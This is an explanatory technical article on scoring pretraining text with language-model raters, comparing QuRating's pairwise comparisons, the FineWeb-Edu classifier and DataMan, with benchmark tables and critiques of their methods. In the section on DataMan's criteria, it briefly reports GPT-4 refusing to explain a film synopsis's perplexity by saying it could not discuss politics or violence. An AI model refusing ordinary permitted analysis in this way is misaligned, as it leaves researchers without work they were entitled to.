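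Suppose the teacher does compare the notes with the blog, and prefers the notes only 90 percent of the time. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the fitting procedure picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely. These are about 2.6 for the notes, 1.7 for the forum answer and 0 for the blog. They imply that the teacher prefers the notes to the forum answer 70 percent of the time, the forum answer to the blog 85 percent of the time, and the notes to the blog 93 percent of the time.

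In its original form, the model has a separate score for each item, so it can't score an item that nobody has compared. Wettig and colleagues replaced these scores with a neural network that reads one text and outputs its score. During training, the network scores both texts in a pair, the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability, and the training software adjusts the network to bring that probability closer to the teacher's confidence. After training, the network can score any document without comparing it to another.

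The network was Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, with one output for each criterion. It picked the teacher's preferred text in over 93 percent of held-out pairs. A network of the same design trained from random weights reached 85 to 88 percent, so a network can learn most of the teacher's preferences without pretraining, but pretraining roughly halves the errors.

These figures cover only pairs for which at least 75 percent of the teacher's answers favored the same text. Wettig and colleagues dropped the rest from training and testing because they suspected that the position bias had caused many of the close results. For writing style, 72 percent of all pairs met this threshold, but only 27 percent of pairs in which both texts came from the code-sharing site GitHub did. Dropping close pairs removes noise, but it also removes evidence that two texts are about equally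 good, which the Bradley-Terry formula would otherwise use to pull their scores together.

### Selecting with a temperature

Wettig and colleagues rescaled the documents' scores to a standard deviation of 1, then sampled documents without replacement, giving document i a weight of e^(s_i/τ), where s_i is its rescaled score. The lower the temperature τ, the more the score matters. A document that scores two standard deviations above another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first at τ = 2 and 7.4 times as likely at τ = 1. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes top-k selection, and at very high τ it becomes nearly uniform random sampling.

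Wettig and colleagues also show that training on a sample weighted this way approximates pretraining a model on the whole corpus and then using reinforcement learning to train it to produce higher-scoring text. Here τ sets the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The result assumes a very large corpus and a model that learns it well.

They tested the scores by selecting 30 billion tokens from a pool of 260 billion and training 1.3-billion-parameter models on them from scratch. All selections kept the pool's proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from the same corpus and the average score over ten benchmark tasks.

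| Selection | Perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.2 |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise, τ = 2 | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Writing style, top-k | 10.53 | 43.4 |
| Educational value, top-k | 10.59 | 46.7 |
| Random, 45 billion tokens | 8.46 | 46.8 |

Selecting for writing style gave the best perplexity of the four criteria but almost no downstream gain. Its lead in perplexity was only 0.01, and all four criteria were within 0.03 of each other, while their benchmark averages ranged from 45.0 to 46.7. Choosing among them by perplexity would have meant picking the one with the lowest benchmark average. Performance on the two world-knowledge tasks fell slightly under the writing-style selection, from 14.9 to 14.1. Well-written prose presumably contains no more of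 the facts these tasks test than other text does.

Selecting for educational value worked best. At τ = 2, it beat random selection on all ten tasks and nearly matched a model trained on 50 percent more random text. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Wettig and colleagues also ordered a random selection by required expertise, which raised the average by 0.6 points with the easy text first and 0.5 with the hard text first.

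### FineWeb-Edu: points out of five

The alternative is pointwise rating, in which the teacher grades one text at a time. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used it to build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the best-known rating model. They credit the idea to the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3, who had filtered their own unpublished training data for educational content.

Penedo and colleagues asked their teacher, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to judge whether a web page would be useful for teaching in primary and grade school. The prompt awards points one at a time:

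| Point | What the page offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertising |
| 2 | Material relevant to education, though possibly superficial or disorganized |
| 3 | A coherent introduction to ideas from school curricula, perhaps incomplete |
| 4 | Something like a textbook chapter at grade-school level, with little irrelevant material |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material for that level, with detailed and easy-to-follow reasoning |

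The teacher justifies its total in up to 100 words and then gives the score. In trials, this additive scale worked better than asking for a single grade. Penedo and colleagues chose the school level to stop the teacher from favoring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. As a result, an excellent graduate-level text can't earn the top marks, since the fourth point requires that the concepts not be too advanced and the fifth rules out "complex content".

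The teacher rated 460,000 pages from one snapshot of Common Crawl. Penedo and colleagues trained on 410,000 of them and held out 50,000 for testing. Their small model was a linear regression on top of Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an embedding model they left unchanged. They rounded the regression's output to a whole number and kept pages scoring 3 or more.

At that threshold, the classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent against the teacher's ratings. F1 combines precision, the share of pages kept by the classifier that the teacher would also have kept, with recall, the share of pages the teacher would have kept that the classifier also kept. If precision and recall were equal, the teacher would have rejected nearly one in five of the pages the classifier kept.

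Scoring the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the parent corpus, took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on data filtered at several thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best average score, balancing gains on knowledge and reasoning tests against performance on others such as HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

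The main test compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent, and on ARC's science questions from 46 to 57 percent. The model trained on the filtered corpus reached about 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the one trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed 300 billion to reach the same score.

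The educational filter made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, though. The model trained on filtered data had a perplexity of 18.3 on a sample of Common Crawl, compared with 14.5 for the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On academic papers it did better, with a perplexity of 10.2 compared with 12.2. The benchmark gains therefore came with a narrower model, as they did with strict reference-set selection.

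### Successors in 2025 and 2026

QuRating and the FineWeb-Edu classifier are now mainly starting points. Later projects have changed the teacher model, combined several scorers, or collected more than one kind of rating.

NVIDIA trained a scorer on the FineWeb-Edu text samples with ratings from a different teacher, Mixtral 8x22B. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the original FineWeb-Edu scorer and two NVIDIA versions on 100,000 random web pages, the average scores were all between 1.17 and 1.19. This suggests that the teachers gave similar ratings on average, although they may have rated different pages highly. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combined several classifiers because filters like FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's discard about 90 percent of the data, which leaves too little for, say, a 15-trillion-token training run.

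Idahl and colleagues object to rating a document with a single score. A legal analysis may be carefully reasoned and still rate poorly as teaching material, while a well-made lesson may be full of advertising. Their propella-1 models, which have up to 4 billion parameters, label documents in 57 languages on 18 properties, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. The teacher models were given a manual of about 8,000 words. The small models need only a short prompt because they learned most of the manual's content in training.

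On 3,000 test documents, the largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 would be perfect, and did better than several much larger general-purpose models. It takes far more compute to run than a linear regression. At its measured speed on an H100, processing 15 trillion tokens would take at least 83,000 hours, about 14 times as long as FineWeb-Edu's scoring took.

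*Edu-QuRating* (2026), a direct successor to the pairwise method, uses the same Bradley-Terry training with a newer teacher, GPT-4.1-mini, and focuses on several dimensions of educational quality. Once trained, its scorer also rates one text at a time.

Another option is to keep all the text and show the model each document's rating. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a 30-billion-parameter model rate documents, without training a small copy, and put a label such as "high" or "medium-low" before each one. The trained model can learn from weak documents without treating them as examples to imitate, and users ask for high-quality output by supplying the "high" label. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, against 43.1 with ordinary training. Only the mathematics and code documents carried labels in that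 run, and scores in those subjects rose most.

### Pairs or points?

DataMan is trained on pointwise ratings from GPT-4, which scores each document on its own. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defends pointwise rating over QuRating's pairwise comparisons on grounds of cost, accuracy and theory.

DataMan argues that rating documents one at a time is more efficient because N documents need N ratings, whereas pairwise rating takes N(N − 1) comparisons, with 40 predictions for each. That figure assumes every document is compared with every other in both orders, which would take about 250 billion comparisons for the 500,000 documents in QuRating's training sample. Wettig and colleagues used 250,000 pairs, so each document appeared in one pair on average. They then scored the other documents individually with the trained network, as DataMan does.

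With the original Bradley-Terry model, one comparison per document would be useless, because nothing would connect one pair with the next. The network connects them by giving similar texts similar scores. Even without a network, a modest number of comparisons is enough. For small collections, Cui and colleagues compared each document with seven others and fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, which would take 3,500 comparisons for a thousand documents instead of 999,000. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends the same approach for ranking exam questions, citing evidence that the Bradley-Terry model does slightly better than counting wins when many pairs are missing.

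Wettig and colleagues also needed the 40 predictions to estimate GPT-3.5's confidence, because OpenAI didn't then give them access to its probabilities. If a teacher's probabilities were available, one query for each order would be enough.

Pairwise rating takes more prompts per document than rating documents individually, but only by a fixed factor. GPT-3.5 judged less well when asked about all four criteria together, so QuRating used a separate prompt for each combination of criterion and document order. Its teacher therefore read each document in eight prompts to produce four kinds of judgment, while DataMan's teacher produced fourteen ratings and a subject label from one prompt. QuRating still cost less, at $2,820 compared with $13,858 for DataMan, largely because DataMan used GPT-4, a much more expensive teacher.

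Once a scorer is trained, the form of the ratings it was trained on doesn't affect how much compute it takes to run. The QuRating scorer needed 520 H100 hours to score 260 billion tokens, about five times as many hours per token as the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but it is a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters compared with 110 million.

### Telling similar texts apart

The main evidence for comparing pairs of texts rather than grading each one is a test by Wettig and colleagues. They ranked ten texts by writing style, from an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down to random characters, then had GPT-3.5 grade each text from 1 to 10 and, separately, compare all 45 pairs. Agreement with their ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation), was 0.79 for pairs and 0.61 for grades. Ignoring ties, comparing put about 40 of the 45 pairs in the same order as their ranking,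 while grading put about 36. The test used only ten texts, one criterion and an old teacher model.

Peng and colleagues ran DataMan on the same ten texts, and it gave six of them an overall score of 4 out of 5: the novel, a featured Wikipedia article, a news report, a film review, a restaurant review and a Reddit post. They argue that this is reasonable because even people struggle to separate the best texts, and a builder should accept any document of adequate quality. That is a fair argument for a loose filter, but a builder who wants only the best tenth of a pool can't find it among documents with the same score. DataMan's teacher gave 4 or 5 to more than three quarters of its sample.

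Pointwise rating doesn't have to be this coarse. The sum of DataMan's other thirteen ratings separates the same six texts, ranging from 48 for the restaurant review to 58 for the Wikipedia article. The FineWeb-Edu regression also produces fractional scores before rounding. Cui and colleagues normally rate single documents and compare pairs only for heavily curated collections, where the single ratings bunch together.

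Peng and colleagues also scored 58,824 documents with both DataMan and QuRating. The results were broadly similar for the best and worst documents. But DataMan gave overall scores ranging from 3 to 5 to ten documents that had nearly equal scores in the middle of QuRating's rankings. Peng and colleagues conclude that pairwise rating is poor at distinguishing small differences. Noise in DataMan's scores could produce the same result, as could differences in something that QuRating's four criteria don't cover, such as spelling.

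Their theoretical argument is a bound on ranking error. It uses NDCG, a measure that equals 1 when the highest-rated documents come first, and has the form

1 − NDCG ≤ C × √L

Here L is the sum of the squared differences between the small model's ratings and the teacher's, and C depends on how many places in the ranking count. As L approaches zero, the ranking must approach the teacher's. The bound is correct but of little use for judging DataMan in practice. If only the top ten places count, C is at least 0.24 on a five-point scale, so the bound exceeds 1 once L passes 18. Because NDCG can't be negative, every ranking satisfies the bound beyond that point. A scorer that is off by one point on every fifth document would reach an L of 18 after about 90 documents. DataMan's training also minimized a text-prediction loss rather than the squared error in the formula. A guarantee about copying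 a teacher's ratings is also no evidence that ratings are better than comparisons.

### What a score of 3 means

One advantage of single ratings is that each score has a stated meaning. A 3 from the FineWeb-Edu classifier is supposed to mean a usable introduction to a school subject, whatever else is in the pool. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed meaning of this kind. As *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) points out in a proposal for ranking conference papers, adding the same number to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A QuRating score of 1.5 therefore means only that a text ranks above those with lower scores.

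But the stated meaning holds only if the teacher applies the scale as written. Suppose a teacher rates every page 0.77 points too high. Its comparisons between pages would still be correct, but a threshold of 3 would admit many pages that should score lower. With FineWeb-Edu, lowering the threshold by one point quadruples the amount of text kept, so an error of that size could change the corpus a great deal. The proposal on conference papers favors comparisons partly because they should change less than grades when the model or prompt changes.

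*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites similar evidence from human raters, a 2017 study in which scores built from people's pairwise choices were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. It notes that studies of language models often test one method without adequately comparing it with the other. Comparing QuRating with FineWeb-Edu can't isolate the effect of the rating method, because the two also differ in teacher, definition of quality, small model and data pool.

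The absolute level of the scores matters mainly when filtering with a fixed threshold. If every score is too high by the same amount, top-k selection still picks the same documents, and temperature sampling doesn't change because it depends only on the differences between scores.

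## How DataMan was built and how well it copies its teacher

DataMan, short for Data Manager, has 1.5 billion parameters. It learned from GPT-4 to give texts fourteen ratings, each from 1 to 5, and to label them by subject. Peng and colleagues wanted a definition of quality that didn't rest on their own intuition, so they used GPT-4 both to help write it and to apply it.

### From unusual perplexity to a list of criteria

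Peng and colleagues call their method "reverse thinking". They reason that a language model's abilities are related to perplexity, so whatever makes a text's perplexity unusual should point to traits that matter in training data. They took the documents in the top and bottom 2 percent of perplexity from each source in their corpus, then gave GPT-4 each document and its perplexity and asked it to explain why the value was unusually high or low.

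A list of monthly rainfall figures had a perplexity of 1.19, close to the minimum of 1. GPT-4 attributed this to the list's fixed format, repetition and lack of complex syntax. A badly scanned page of philosophy was at the high end, with a perplexity of 185. GPT-4 attributed this to the dense terminology and difficult subject as well as the garbled characters. It attributed a poem's perplexity of 72 to metaphors, odd line breaks and invented words.

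Some of the explanations look doubtful. GPT-4 attributed a Bible passage's perplexity of 1.07 to fixed vocabulary and internal coherence. A likelier reason is that the model had seen the passage many times in training and could nearly recite it. When asked to explain the low perplexity of a synopsis of a film about a fugitive radical, GPT-4 replied that, as an AI model, it couldn't discuss topics such as politics, religion and violence. Peng and colleagues recorded this refusal as a reason for the low perplexity, under "Proportion of Sensitive Topics".

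The explanations produced thirteen initial criteria. GPT-4 then ranked these by importance, dropped some, merged others and added new ones. Knowledge novelty appears only after this step, so it doesn't seem to come from the perplexity analysis. The team then reworded the criteria so that a higher score always meant better text, and added an Overall Score.

| Criterion | What earns a higher score |
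|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fewer errors of grammar, reference and spelling, and more accurate expression |
| Coherence | More fluent expression and stronger logical connection |
| Language consistency | Less mixing of languages |
| Semantic density | A greater share of valid information, with less that is irrelevant or redundant |
| Knowledge novelty | Newer, more cutting-edge knowledge and more insightful views |
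| Topic focus | Less straying from the main theme |
| Creativity | More creative elements in the expression |
| Professionalism | More technical terms, used more accurately, and more specialist expression |
| Style consistency | A more even style, with suitable transitions where it changes |
| Grammatical diversity | More varied and correct grammatical structures |
| Structural standardization | A clearer structure and a more standard format |
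| Originality | Less repetition and similar content within the text |
| Sensitivity | More appropriate handling of sensitive topics, and less inappropriate content |
| Overall Score | A better text taken as a whole, strong in all respects |

Some of DataMan's quality criteria have misleading names. "Accuracy" mostly measures whether the language is correct, not whether the statements are true, and a text can score high on "originality" just by not repeating itself.

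The subject label is one of fifteen domains: medicine, finance, law, education, technology, entertainment, mathematics, coding, government, culture, transportation, retail e-commerce, telecommunication, agriculture and other. Peng and colleagues chose them based on which industries use language models, how many specialized models each industry had, and how much attention those models received, for example in GitHub stars. The list therefore reflects commercial interest more than the contents of the web. It has no domain for the natural sciences, and "other" is the largest category, at 23 percent of the pool.

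### Why odd perplexity is weak evidence of quality

GPT-4 had each text's perplexity before explaining it, and a capable model can produce a plausible reason for almost any number. Testing a reason would require changing the trait it cites and measuring perplexity again, for instance by repairing the scanned philosophy page while keeping its terminology. If the perplexity fell to an ordinary level, the scanning errors, not the terminology, had raised it.

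Even a correct explanation of a text's perplexity doesn't show whether the trait behind it is good or bad. Repetition and regular formatting both lower perplexity, but DataMan penalizes repetition and rewards regular formatting. Spelling errors and creative expression both raise it, and DataMan treats them in opposite ways too. Two criteria reversed direction during the rewording. "Topic diversity" in the initial list became topic focus, and "style variability" in the second list became style consistency. So the perplexity analysis supplied traits to measure, but the choice of which end of each scale was better came from GPT-4 and the researchers.

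How well a trained model predicts a text is also an imperfect guide to what a new model would learn from it. The poem and the scanned page are both hard to predict, but only the scanned page is broken. To find out whether a trait helps training, researchers have to train models on text with more and less of it.

The criteria may still be good. Most are things an editor might list without any help from perplexity, and Peng and colleagues trained models on text selected by each one. The evidence for the criteria has to come from those models, because the derivation can't justify them.

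### Prompt, labels and training

For the final ratings, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step. They gave it no worked examples, because examples might have biased ratings across such different kinds of text. A separate instruction described GPT-4 as an expert and urged it to use the full scale, including the extremes. They found that this produced more finely differentiated ratings than the usual "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4 still rated most documents 4 or 5 overall, and only 1.3 percent a 1.

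The paper gives the size of the labelled sample as 35,700 documents in the main text and 356,978 in the appendix. The larger number is almost certainly right, because the appendix's counts by source add up to exactly 356,978. Its counts by domain add up to 339,778, which is 17,200 fewer, the combined size of a validation set and a test set of 8,600 documents each. The labels cost $13,858, or about 4 cents per document if the larger number is right.

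SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated version of the open corpus RedPajama, supplied 81 percent of the documents. Peng and colleagues capped documents at 2,048 tokens, with an average of 810, so DataMan learned from longer texts than the QuRating scorer did. Only about 27,000 documents had an Overall Score below 3, so the team repeated low-scoring documents, which brought the training set to 425,794. Repetition gives those documents more influence on the small model, but it doesn't add new examples of bad text.

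The small model is Qwen2-1.5B, an open language model from Alibaba. The team trained it to write out the ratings as text, using five passes over the training data, and chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the Overall Score. Of the three versions, one writes all fourteen ratings and the domain, one writes only the Overall Score, and one writes only the domain.

The full version handles 30 documents per second on a single A800, an Nvidia data-center GPU, and the other two handle 60. Writing one token instead of fifteen only doubles the speed, presumably because the model still has to read the whole document. Scoring the 437 million documents in the team's pool would take about 4,000 GPU hours with the full version and 2,000 with the score-only version. A 15-trillion-token corpus, the size of FineWeb, would take the full version about 131,000 hours. The FineWeb-Edu classifier needed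 6,000 hours, although on a faster chip. To save money, Peng and colleagues suggest using the score-only version or a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and running cheaper filters first.

### Agreement with GPT-4

The team measured accuracy as exact agreement with GPT-4's ratings on the 8,600 test documents. The full version's accuracy averaged 79.2 percent across the fourteen ratings and was 86 percent on the domain. The table gives its accuracy on each rating and two sets of correlations.

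| Rating | Exact match with GPT-4 | Correlation with Overall Score | Correlation with predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.8% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Coherence | 84.1% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Language consistency | 76.7% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Semantic density | 82.2% | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Knowledge novelty | 78.4% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Topic focus | 78.6% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Creativity | 79.5% | 0.30 | −0.49 |
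| Professionalism | 76.8% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Style consistency | 76.4% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Grammatical diversity | 73.9% | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Structural standardization | 74.8% | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Originality | 92.3% | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity | 75.6% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Overall Score | 81.3% | – | 0.23 |

DataMan matched GPT-4's exact Overall Score 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for the score-only version. The full version generates the thirteen specific ratings before the overall one, which may help it the way working through a problem helps before answering. If so, the score-only version halves the computing time partly by skipping useful work.

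Accuracy rises to 97.5 percent if the five levels become two, with 3 or above counting as a pass. But a scorer that passed every document would have been right about 94 percent of the time, because GPT-4 rated only about 6 percent of the test documents below 3. That share follows from the overall accuracy and DataMan's accuracy on each group, which was 98.5 percent for documents GPT-4 rated 3 or above and 81.6 percent for the rest.

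The 81.6 percent figure matters most for filtering, because it means that nearly one in five weak documents passes a threshold of 3. The harm depends on the pool. In a pool of 1,000 documents with the test set's mix, about 59 would be weak. Around 11 of those would pass, along with 927 good ones, so only about 1 percent of the kept text would be weak. If half the pool were weak, 92 weak documents would pass at the same error rates, along with 493 good ones, and 16 percent of the kept text would be weak. The error rates might differ in such a pool, however. Peng and colleagues blame the weaker result on a shortage of low-quality examples and say they want to collect more.

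The DataMan paper also argues that the mistakes are mostly small, and the figures support this. Of the weak documents, 15.5 percent were ones that GPT-4 rated 2 and DataMan rated 3, and 2.7 percent were 2s that DataMan rated above 3. Only 0.2 percent were 1s that passed. DataMan failed 0.2 percent of the documents that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5.

But this breakdown concerns the pass mark between 2 and 3, and the team's best-known selection takes only documents scoring 5. DataMan gave 18.7 percent of the test documents the wrong level, but put only 2.5 percent on the wrong side of the pass mark. Since so few documents scored below 3, most of the other 16 percent or so must be mix-ups among 3, 4 and 5. Neither the 97.5 percent figure nor the breakdown shows how often DataMan confuses a 4 with a 5, which builders who keep only the 5s need to know.

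### How the team checked GPT-4 against people

All these figures treat GPT-4's ratings as correct. To check whether GPT-4 agreed with people, Peng and colleagues selected ten documents that an independent panel had rated high and ten it had rated low on each of the thirteen specific criteria. They chose the documents to ensure a clear gap between the two groups.

The good and bad examples often differed in genre. For accuracy, the good examples were academic journals, technical manuals and professional reports, while the bad ones were social media posts, personal blogs and informal emails. For professionalism, the low group included children's literature. A teacher could pass such a test by classifying documents by genre, without assessing how well a particular manual was written. The test didn't include harder distinctions, between two manuals or between a score of 4 and a 5.

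The team also tuned the prompt on the same documents, so good agreement on them is partly a result of the tuning. A separate set would have been a fairer test. There was no set for the Overall Score, the rating that the strongest selection depends on.

### The ranking-error bound

Peng and colleagues defend single ratings with a bound that goes back to work on search engines. Chen, Liu and colleagues list two bounds for models that rate items one at a time in *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank* (2009). The first uses the sum of the squared errors. The second uses the number of wrong ratings and has a different constant, which is fifteen times as large when only the top places in the ranking count.

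DataMan's version combines the constant from the second bound with the squared errors from the first. It still holds for whole-number ratings, because every wrong rating adds at least 1 to the squared error, but it is looser than necessary.

DataMan's text-generation loss doesn't depend on how far a wrong rating is from the correct one. If the correct digit is 5, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 4 or on 1. Squared error would be sixteen times as large for the second mistake. Peng and colleagues considered training DataMan as a classifier instead, which would have taken less compute to run, but worried about switching to a different kind of learning after pretraining. In practice DataMan seldom makes large errors, so it seems to have learned the order of the digits even though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

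As their main result, Chen and colleagues proved similar guarantees for methods that learn from pairs. One of these methods, RankNet, uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry training behind QuRating.

### How far the fourteen ratings differ

In GPT-4's ratings of the labelled sample, the thirteen specific criteria have an average pairwise correlation of 0.55. Coherence and style consistency are the most correlated pair, at 0.87, and seven of the 78 pairs reach 0.80 or more. Creativity is less correlated with the other criteria. Its highest correlation is 0.49, with grammatical diversity, and its correlation with professionalism is −0.08.

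Good writing often has several virtues at once, so some overlap between the ratings is natural. GPT-4 also gave all the ratings in a single answer, so a good impression on one criterion may have raised the others, as happens with human judges. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt would show how much of the overlap comes from this, but it would take about fourteen times as many queries.

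Peng and colleagues describe the Overall Score as a combination of the other thirteen criteria, weighted by the language model rather than by a fixed formula. Judging by the correlations, it mostly follows coherence, semantic density, style consistency, structural standardization and accuracy, all at 0.81 or above, and has little connection with creativity (0.30). A builder who selects by Overall Score is thus mainly selecting orderly, informative prose. The criteria overlap so much that the correlations can't be read as weights, and sensitivity may look unimportant (0.53) simply because nearly every document scores close to 5 on it.

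The last column of the table compares DataMan's ratings with how well another model, Llama-2-7B, predicted the same documents. The original figure labels this measure negative log-likelihood, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. But the signs only make sense if higher values mean easier text, because creative text is then harder to predict and standardized text easier. The column therefore most likely shows plain log-likelihood.

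Peng and colleagues conclude from these mostly low correlations that their criteria are independent of perplexity. That is too strong for structural standardization, professionalism and creativity, whose correlations are between 0.47 and 0.55 in absolute value. The Overall Score would also have a low correlation if bad text lies at both extremes of perplexity, with rainfall lists at one end and garbled scans at the other. A correlation measures a steady rise or fall, so it would largely miss a pattern in which the best documents are in the middle.

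### Choosing 30 billion tokens from five levels

Peng and colleagues used DataMan to rate DataPajama, a 447-billion-token subset of SlimPajama, and selected 30-billion-token subsets to train test models. They used top-k selection for the thirteen specific criteria and drew from one level at a time for the Overall Score. They kept each source's share the same as in the full pool and used the domain labels to keep the subjects varied.

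With whole-number ratings, a top-k rule runs into ties. Let w be a group's share of the pool, where a group is a source or a domain within one, and let B be the 30-billion-token budget, so that the group should supply wB tokens. Let t be the lowest rating needed to reach that amount, and write N(t) for the group's tokens with that rating and N(>t) for its tokens with higher ones. If the software breaks ties at random, a document with rating r has this chance of selection:

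- 1, if r > t
- [wB − N(>t)] / N(t), if r = t
- 0, if r < t

The next table shows why only the second line matters for the Overall Score. The pool's documents average about 1,023 tokens, which suggests that they are pieces of 1,024 tokens, the most the test models could read at once. The token counts below assume this length.

| Overall Score | Share of pool | Tokens (billions) | Chance of selection in a 30-billion-token draw from this level |
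|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 174 | 17% |
| 4 | 45.3% | 203 | 15% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 37 | 81% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 30 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4 | too few tokens |

Documents with an Overall Score of 5 make up 38.8 percent of the pool, while the budget of 30 billion tokens is 6.7 percent of it. Selecting at Overall Score 5 therefore means discarding everything rated 4 or lower and drawing about one in six of the remaining documents at random. The threshold admits the top 39 percent, which makes it much looser than DCLM's filter, which kept 10 percent, although DataPajama had already been cleaned more than a raw crawl.

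Keeping the source shares fixed doesn't change this. The selection takes 6.7 percent of each source, and documents rated 5 make up more than that in all of them, from 11 percent of the text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to 84 percent of the scientific papers from arXiv. A Stack Exchange document rated 5 therefore has roughly a 61 percent chance of selection, while an arXiv paper with the same rating has an 8 percent chance. Balancing the domains would shift these chances somewhat.

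Low-rated text is scarce. Documents rated 1 contain under 4 billion tokens, so filling the token budget from them would mean repeating each one about eight times or adding other text. Documents rated 2 can barely fill it even if practically all of them are used. The source shares then can't stay fixed, because 2s make up 11 percent of C4, one of the web sources, but only about 1 percent of GitHub. Training sets made of 2s and 5s would therefore differ in their mix of sources as well as in quality.

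DataMan could make finer distinctions between documents if its software used the probability the model assigns to each digit, instead of keeping only the digit it writes. Suppose the model gives one document a 95 percent chance of being a 5 and another a 55 percent chance, with the remainder on 4 in both cases. Averaging the digits weighted by their probabilities would give scores of 4.95 and 4.55, so a top-k rule could rank the two. How meaningful that ranking is would depend on how well DataMan separates 4s from 5s.

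## Do DataMan's ratings pick text that trains better models?

Copying GPT-4's ratings well is useful only if models learn more from the text GPT-4 rates highly. Peng and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on each selection, and DataMan's best selection beat every alternative they listed. An outside test on web pages found a much smaller benefit. Part of DataMan's published lead probably comes from differences in how the models were trained.

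### The main experiment

Each test model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch for one pass over 30 billion tokens. Peng and colleagues tested the models on the same ten tasks that Wettig and colleagues had used for QuRating: five in reading comprehension, three in commonsense reasoning and two in world knowledge. Random guessing would average about 30 percent, because six of the tasks offer four choices, three offer two, and one requires a free-form answer.

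| Training text | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.9 |
| Random sample, 45 billion tokens | 46.8 |
| QuRating, educational value (τ = 2) | 46.7 |
| DataMan, professionalism (lowest of the thirteen criteria) | 46.9 |
| DataMan, style consistency (highest of the thirteen) | 48.7 |
| DataMan, Overall Score 1 | 38.4 |
| DataMan, Overall Score 2 | 43.4 |
| DataMan, Overall Score 3 | 44.6 |
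| DataMan, Overall Score 4 | 47.9 |
| DataMan, Overall Score 5 | 49.1 |

Peng and colleagues report that models trained on text selected by the thirteen specific criteria beat the model trained on text selected for educational value, the best earlier method they tested, by 0.4 to 4.3 percent. These gains are relative. In percentage points they run from 0.2 to 2.0, with the best criterion scoring 48.7 against 46.7 for educational value. The model trained on documents with an Overall Score of 5 beat the educational value model by 2.4 points, and it also beat a model trained on 50 percent more text chosen at random.

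Much of that lead came from tasks about everyday situations. On HellaSwag, the Score 5 model got 51.5 percent, compared with 45.4 for text chosen for educational value and 44.0 for random text. On science questions, DataMan had no advantage over QuRating's strictest selection, which kept only the documents with the highest educational value. The model trained on that selection got 66.6 percent on ARC-Easy, slightly above the Score 5 model's 66.1, but it averaged only 54.9 on the commonsense tasks, compared with 60.2 for the Score 5 model.

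Two of the ten tasks, MMLU and the logic test LogiQA, provide almost no evidence about the selections, because every model scored between 22 and 29 percent on them and guessing gives 25. But they make up a fifth of the average, which is enough to change the order of the criteria. Style consistency ranks first partly because of an unusually high 28.7 on LogiQA. Without these two tasks, grammatical diversity would be ahead of it, 54.2 to 54.1.

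### A longer run and two further tests

Peng and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 60 billion tokens. The model trained on random text scored 47.6, compared with 47.9 for text selected for educational value and 50.6 for text with an Overall Score of 5. DataMan's lead over random text fell from 4.2 points to 3.0, and the lead of educational value shrank to 0.3. The Score 5 model from the shorter run scored 49.1, still higher than the model trained on twice as much random text.

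To test instruction following, they trained the models further on 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot exchanges. GPT-4o then picked the better of two models' responses to each of 1,000 other instructions. The DataMan models won 67.1 to 78.5 percent of the comparisons against the educational-value model, with Overall Score 5 at the top of that range. With 1,000 instructions, chance would move a win rate by only about 3 points either way, so GPT-4o clearly preferred the DataMan models. But GPT-4 helped write DataMan's criteria and supplied its training labels. If GPT-4o favors the same kind of prose as GPT-4, the win rates partly reflect the preferences used to select the training text. Human judges would be a more independent check.

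In the last test, Peng and colleagues used DataMan's subject labels to select highly rated documents about medicine, law or finance. They continued training the Score 5 model on these documents, then tested it on three related MMLU subjects for each field. Scores rose in eight of the nine subjects, but most stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and many of the tests are short. The medical genetics score rose from 22 to 30 percent, which is eight more correct answers out of 100. Econometrics and jurisprudence gained two correct answers each.

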